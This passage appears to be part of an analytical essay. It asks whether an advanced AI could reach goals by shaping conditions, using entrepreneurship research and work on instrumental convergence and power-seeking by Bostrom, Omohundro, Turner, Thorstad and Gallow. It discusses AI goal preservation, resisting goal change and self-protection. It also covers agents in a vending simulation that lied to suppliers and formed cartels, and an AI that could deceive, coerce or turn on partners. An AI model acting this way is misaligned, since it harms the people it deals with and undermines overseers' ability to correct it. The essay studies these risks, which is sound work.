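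The experiment could also test whether control works without prediction. In half the runs, each agent would record what it expected each action to do before taking it. The other runs would skip this step, in case writing down predictions changes how an agent reasons. It would support Sarasvathy if commitment-seeking agents succeeded even when their predictions were poor, but if only those with accurate predictions succeeded, it would support critics who think founders have to know the effects of their actions.

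The researchers should report the worst loss and the share of runs that end in bankruptcy as well as the average profit. They should also count sales to buyers who had no part in the design. They would need to vary the buyers' hidden rules between runs and keep them secret until the tests were over, so that no model could recall them the way Fable 5.2 did.

Such an experiment would be much cheaper than a trial with founders. A year of Vending-Bench 2 costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol. At that price, 50 runs for each of the three main groups at each of three values of m would cost about $46,800.

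Its main weakness is that the researchers would decide in advance how buyers can change, so the market could not contain a product that no researcher had imagined. Real people spending their own money could replace some of the simulated buyers and ask for whatever they liked. That version would be slower and more expensive, but it could test whether an agent can recognise a good idea from someone else.

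## Could an advanced AI reach its goals by creating the conditions it needs?

An advanced AI could probably make some goals less dependent on forecasts by changing the conditions around it. But the record of expert entrepreneurs is weak evidence that an AI could reach one fixed goal this way. Sarasvathy's evidence concerns people who start companies, and the argument for an AI goes well beyond it. It needs four premises:

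1. Nobody can forecast some distant events well, however skilled they are.
2. An agent can make some goals depend less on those events by changing the conditions in which it acts.
3. An advanced AI would have the means to change conditions and would see the results soon enough to correct its mistakes.
4. Other people, firms, governments and AI systems would not cancel out its efforts.

All four have to hold for the same goal. If an AI wants one particular thing, it doesn't help that another goal would be easier to protect from surprises.

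### Limits on forecasting

In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow into large ones. In the pinball game described in AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Someone who knew the starting position to within the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, would be unsure by more than 2 cm after 12 bounces, because 5¹² is about 244 million. A more intelligent predictor would face the same limit, and measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

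Human societies depend on things that are hard to forecast, such as the weather and other people's inventions, even though they may not behave like pinball machines. Still, a planner often needs to know only the odds. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* accepts that people can predict the statistics of some chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might do so better. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that nobody has shown that people have already found all the predictable patterns in the world. An AI may therefore forecast much that people can't. The premise still holds, because it requires only that some important events remain unpredictable even to an advanced AI.

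### Making a goal depend less on forecasts

Professional pinball players don't have to predict 12 bounces, because they rarely let the ball bounce that often. They catch it with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to the flippers. This example from the pinball essay suggests that someone can plan to do consistently well without being able to predict what will happen, although the essay also argues that they can't.

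One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. Suppose a machine has to keep the ball within 1 cm of a chosen path. If it can correct the path after every bounce, its measurement of the ball's position can be off by 2 mm, but if it can act only after every sixth bounce, the error has to be below 0.0007 mm. The commenter's practical example is a fusion reactor, in which fairly simple but very fast systems control a chaotic plasma.

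A pinball player who could add flippers to the table would have more power than one who could only use those already there. The first player is like a founder who helps to form a market, and the second is like a planner who takes the market as given. Sarasvathy presents non-predictive control as a complement to the predictive methods of science, and an AI could use both.

Control of this kind takes continuing work because, as a comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out, a chaotic system departs from its intended course once the controller loses contact with it. Some goals are much easier to protect from surprises than others. An AI that has to give every child in a town music lessons can replace a teacher who leaves or change the timetable. But an AI that has to make one particular newborn the world's best violinist depends on that child's talents and wishes and on how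 well every rival plays.

### Means and feedback

An AI would have some advantages over a founder. It could run many copies of itself, watch thousands of small trials at once and act on the results within seconds. If people already shop or work through it, it could influence far more of them than a new company can.

The value of greater skill depends on the starting position. One commenter in the pinball discussion observed that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average person who started with enough extra stones. Another replied that people are giving AI as many stones as they can. Both are right. For an AI, the stones are money, access to computers and permission to act, and people still decide how much of each to give it. The AI agents that ran a café and a shop depended on Andon Labs for their budgets and for the legal standing to employ anyone.

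However fast an AI thinks, it may have to wait two years to learn how firms respond to a new law. Such delays can undo most of the benefit of correcting mistakes, as they did for the cook. This premise is strongest for online sales, where results arrive immediately, and weaker for institutions, buildings and reputations.

Most of the real businesses that current AI agents have run have lost money, so these agents fall well short of the advanced AI this section considers. Their losses are only weak evidence about more advanced systems.

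### Opposition

Many goals would meet little resistance. If an AI arranges better bus connections between two towns, most people will be pleased and the rest may not notice. Bringing in partners also reduces resistance, because someone with a stake in a project has less reason to fight it.

An AI should expect resistance if its goal would leave others much worse off. In the contested urn, the player lost her advantage when a rival added as many balls as she did. People who opposed an AI could use other AI systems against it, which would reduce any advantage it had in speed or skill. Shaping events can itself provoke resistance, because it makes the present less predictable for everyone else.

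In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considers the opposite case, a "singleton" that faces no significant rivals and can decide global policy alone. He expects such an agent to have reason to acquire resources without limit, but adds that other powerful agents complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands. So the premise about opposition is most plausible when people share or don't mind the AI's goal, or when the AI has an overwhelming lead, and least plausible when the AI pursues a harmful goal among capable rivals.

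### A fixed goal is a harder test

Expert entrepreneurs can count many different outcomes as success, as when the founders in Sarasvathy's study took one computer game into 18 industries.

This flexibility makes success much easier. Suppose a founder would be happy with any of ten kinds of business, each of which has a 5% chance of being the one she ends up with, so her chance of success is 50%. An AI that must produce one particular business has a 5% chance. If it triples that chance by shaping conditions, it will still fail 85% of the time. How often the founder ends up with a business she likes is therefore a poor guide to how often anyone can bring about a result chosen in advance.

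An AI with one fixed goal fits visionary strategy better than effectuation. Like the radio manager who bets on jazz, it already knows what it wants and tries to persuade others. When a partner asks for a change that would defeat its goal, it has to refuse, mislead the partner or look for someone else. Studies of effectual founders don't show how often visionaries succeed.

An agent with a fixed goal can still be flexible about how to reach it. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns. It could take small steps, seek commitments from others and drop methods that fail. A broad goal also allows flexibility. The goal of "radio tags cheap enough to put everywhere" left Sanjay Sarma's partners plenty to decide, and an AI with an equally broad goal would have many ways to succeed.

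### Would an AI let its goals change?

Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. If he is right, an advanced AI might start a project much as an effectual founder does but resist letting partners change the project's purpose.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality, or skill in choosing means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal to pursue. This is a good reason to doubt that rationality alone would make an AI keep its goals. An AI could still resist change because of how people had trained it, or because it foresaw that a new goal would stop it achieving its current one.

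Bostrom gives reasons for an agent to change its final goals. For example, partners may refuse a deal if they can't trust the AI to keep its side. The AI could then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let the partners verify that it had done so. This would make its commitments credible only if the partners had a reliable way to inspect its goals, and even current AI systems are hard to interpret.

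An AI whose users and partners help set its goals would come much closer to effectuation. Suppose a town asks an AI to find a use for an empty library. A clinic offers to rent two rooms if the entrance has a ramp, and a music teacher offers free lessons in return for a place to practise. The town asked for neither, but the AI changes the plan as people commit. It doesn't have to forecast demand for a combined clinic and music school, because the people who want one have already promised to pay for it or work in it.

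Such an AI would still have to know whether the ramp was safe and whether the music would disturb the patients. The people involved may also have less say in the goals than they seem to. If the AI decides which ideas residents see first, it may receive the requests it has encouraged, much as the delivery app sold more curry by moving it up the list. People who never hear about the project, such as the library's neighbours, have no say. Success would show that an AI can help people find a goal they can reach together, which is easier than reaching a goal the AI chose alone.

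### Starting from means and gathering means

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue some of the same means. The bird-in-hand principle is also about means, but it starts with the means an entrepreneur already has, whereas in instrumental convergence the agent starts with a goal and has reason to acquire more means.

Both approaches can reduce the need for forecasts. A person with spare money, useful skills and several possible suppliers can cope with many futures without knowing which will come. But founders give up some of this freedom with every commitment they accept. An agent that always kept its options open would have trouble building anything with other people.

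In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the thesis. He argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals and themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He warns that an AI with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully.

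In Bostrom's version, five things would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal may give an AI a reason to seek more resources. Suppose an AI has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI has a reason to continue as long as it has nothing better to do. Bostrom adds the condition that the AI doesn't have to give up anything that matters to it to get the extra resources. An AI that also valued stopping promptly, or leaving resources for others, would behave differently.

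### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem related to this thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always takes the best possible actions for those rewards. The theorem concerns which actions are best for most ways of assigning the rewards.

Suppose an agent can either switch off for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. The three possible endings are worth 3, 2 and 1, and there are six ways to assign those values. Switching off is best in two of the six, and entering the room is best in the other four because one of the places there is worth 3. If the room had 99 places, switching off would be best in only 1% of assignments.

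Turner and colleagues generalise this way of counting. Suppose the possibilities that one action opens up include a copy of those that another action opens up, with the same structure but different states. Then, under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

They define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

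V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward in s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its weight a reward keeps for each step of delay. The first factor keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

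If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. With ten places, the power is about 0.91. This is why options can replace a forecast. An agent that doesn't know today which of ten places will be best can do well if it keeps all ten open and finds out which is best before it has to choose.

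However, the theorem does not show that an AI will seize resources or overpower people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense would disempower others. The proof covers only optimal agents that can see everything relevant in a finite world. It also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards.

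### From useful to dangerous

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Thorstad (2026) separates three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: that more power would help an AI reach its goals, that the AI is likely to pursue power, and that it is likely to pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of their people.

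Thorstad objects to the theorem by imagining that the single switched-off state is replaced with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland over either of the rooms that Turner and colleagues' agent could enter. If real agents would behave that way, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if they would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

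This is a strong objection to predicting an AI's behaviour from the number of states alone. It is weaker against the simpler point that an agent with unfinished work has a reason to keep running, because how we count states doesn't affect whether the work gets finished.

Thorstad also expects advanced AI to understand human values well enough to avoid grotesque interpretations of its instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer is limited evidence of what it will do when it has something to gain. Some of the agents in Andon Labs' vending simulation lied to suppliers when they were judged only on their final balance, although models of that generation can explain what is wrong with lying.

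In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings her more resources. But Gallow finds three biases when the choices are more complicated.

Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her choose the first. There are three possible outcomes: she changes her desires and gets the first prize, keeps them and gets the first prize, or keeps them and gets the second. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a two in three chance of preferring to keep her desires, since she can then choose either of the last two outcomes.

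She also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, today's prize is her favourite only 10% of the time. But she won't necessarily protect her life. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. The bias can favour Russian roulette because it offers a chance of more choices.

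The remaining bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow scores each act by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. Under his assumptions, Sia is more likely to choose acts with higher scores. This fits the idea that an agent may shape events to make them more predictable, but it does not imply that the agent would favour attacking people. Gallow notes that a plan to eliminate humanity may leave a lot to chance, because its outcome depends on how people respond.

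These results weaken the claim that disaster is the default outcome, but they don't show that an AI would be safe. Developers do not choose an AI's desires at random, and training could produce a desire for power or a strong aversion to it. Gallow concludes that people need to study whether AI systems will have desires and, if so, which ones they are likely to have. Instrumental convergence may give an AI a reason to seek the means to shape conditions, but it doesn't show that the AI would obtain those means or know how to use them.

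### The five principles at a larger scale

Sarasvathy's principles suit founders partly because most founders can do only limited damage. Someone who starts a lunch service with the pans in her kitchen can't affect many people. An AI that follows the bird-in-hand principle and starts with the means it has might already have access to a bank's payments or a city's traffic lights, so the principle would not keep its first steps small.

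Affordable loss depends on being able to try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an AI that makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. If each failure also has a 10% chance of provoking opposition that ends the project, the chance of success falls to 52%. If half of all failures provoke such opposition, it falls to 18%.

A loss that the AI can tolerate may be a disaster for someone else. If 1,000 copies of an AI each run one independent trial with a one in a thousand chance of doing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. Every copy could stay within its own loss limit, and the group would still probably cause the harm. Small steps are a safe way to learn only if people can undo the failures and someone limits the total risk as well as the risk of each step.

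The crazy-quilt principle depends on consent. A customer's deposit is some evidence that a founder's plan is good because the customer knew roughly what he was paying for and could have refused. If an AI gets the money by lying, it learns only that the lie worked. If it makes a firm so dependent that the firm can't refuse, the firm's agreement isn't evidence for the plan either. Deception and coercion may still produce the outcome the AI wants, so the need for consent limits what counts as effectuation more than it limits what an AI could do. But people who discover that an AI has deceived or coerced them have a strong reason to oppose it.

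Even honest cooperation may not last. Bostrom warns that an AI that cooperates only to serve its goal could turn on its partners once it expects to do better without them. So partners need to know whether the AI values the agreement itself, and whether they could enforce the agreement or leave it if the balance of power changed.

A fixed goal makes it harder to benefit from surprises. The cook who found that customers preferred her conversation to her food could change her goal and become a lecturer, but an AI that had to sell a million lunches could use the discovery only if conversation helped it sell lunches.

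The pilot-in-the-plane principle is harder to apply in a society, where many agents are trying to shape the future at once. While an AI builds up a market, a rival may copy its product, a government may ban it, or another AI may buy all the supplies. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their goals openly could do so to enforce deals with one another. Such deals could reduce conflict between the agents but still harm everyone else, as the cartels in the vending simulation would have harmed real customers.

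### Forecasting skill and the risk from AI

An AI that can't forecast the distant future may still have great influence over it. The owner of a dam may have no idea how much rain will fall next year and still decide which farms get water. Anyone who judges the danger from an AI by how well it predicts the distant future could therefore underestimate that danger. It would be more useful to ask what the AI can act on, how well it understands the effects of its actions, how soon it sees the results, and who could stop or reverse them.

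If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. A weaker player can't predict Stockfish's individual moves but can easily predict that it will win. On this view, the smarter an AI is, the more confident people can be that it will reach its goal. Stockfish's victory is predictable because the rules of chess are fixed, both sides start with nearly equal forces, and people have seen it win many games. An AI in the world might start with far fewer resources than its opponents, who could also change the rules.

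An AI could also influence every part of a system without controlling the result. Suppose a goal requires ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met. The chance that all ten are met is about 0.1%. If an AI raised each condition's chance to 90%, the overall chance would rise about 350-fold, to 35%. The AI would still probably fail, even though it had changed the world a great deal. Its chance would be higher if it could retry the conditions it missed, and lower if others worked against it. The changes it made would affect people whether or not it reached its goal.
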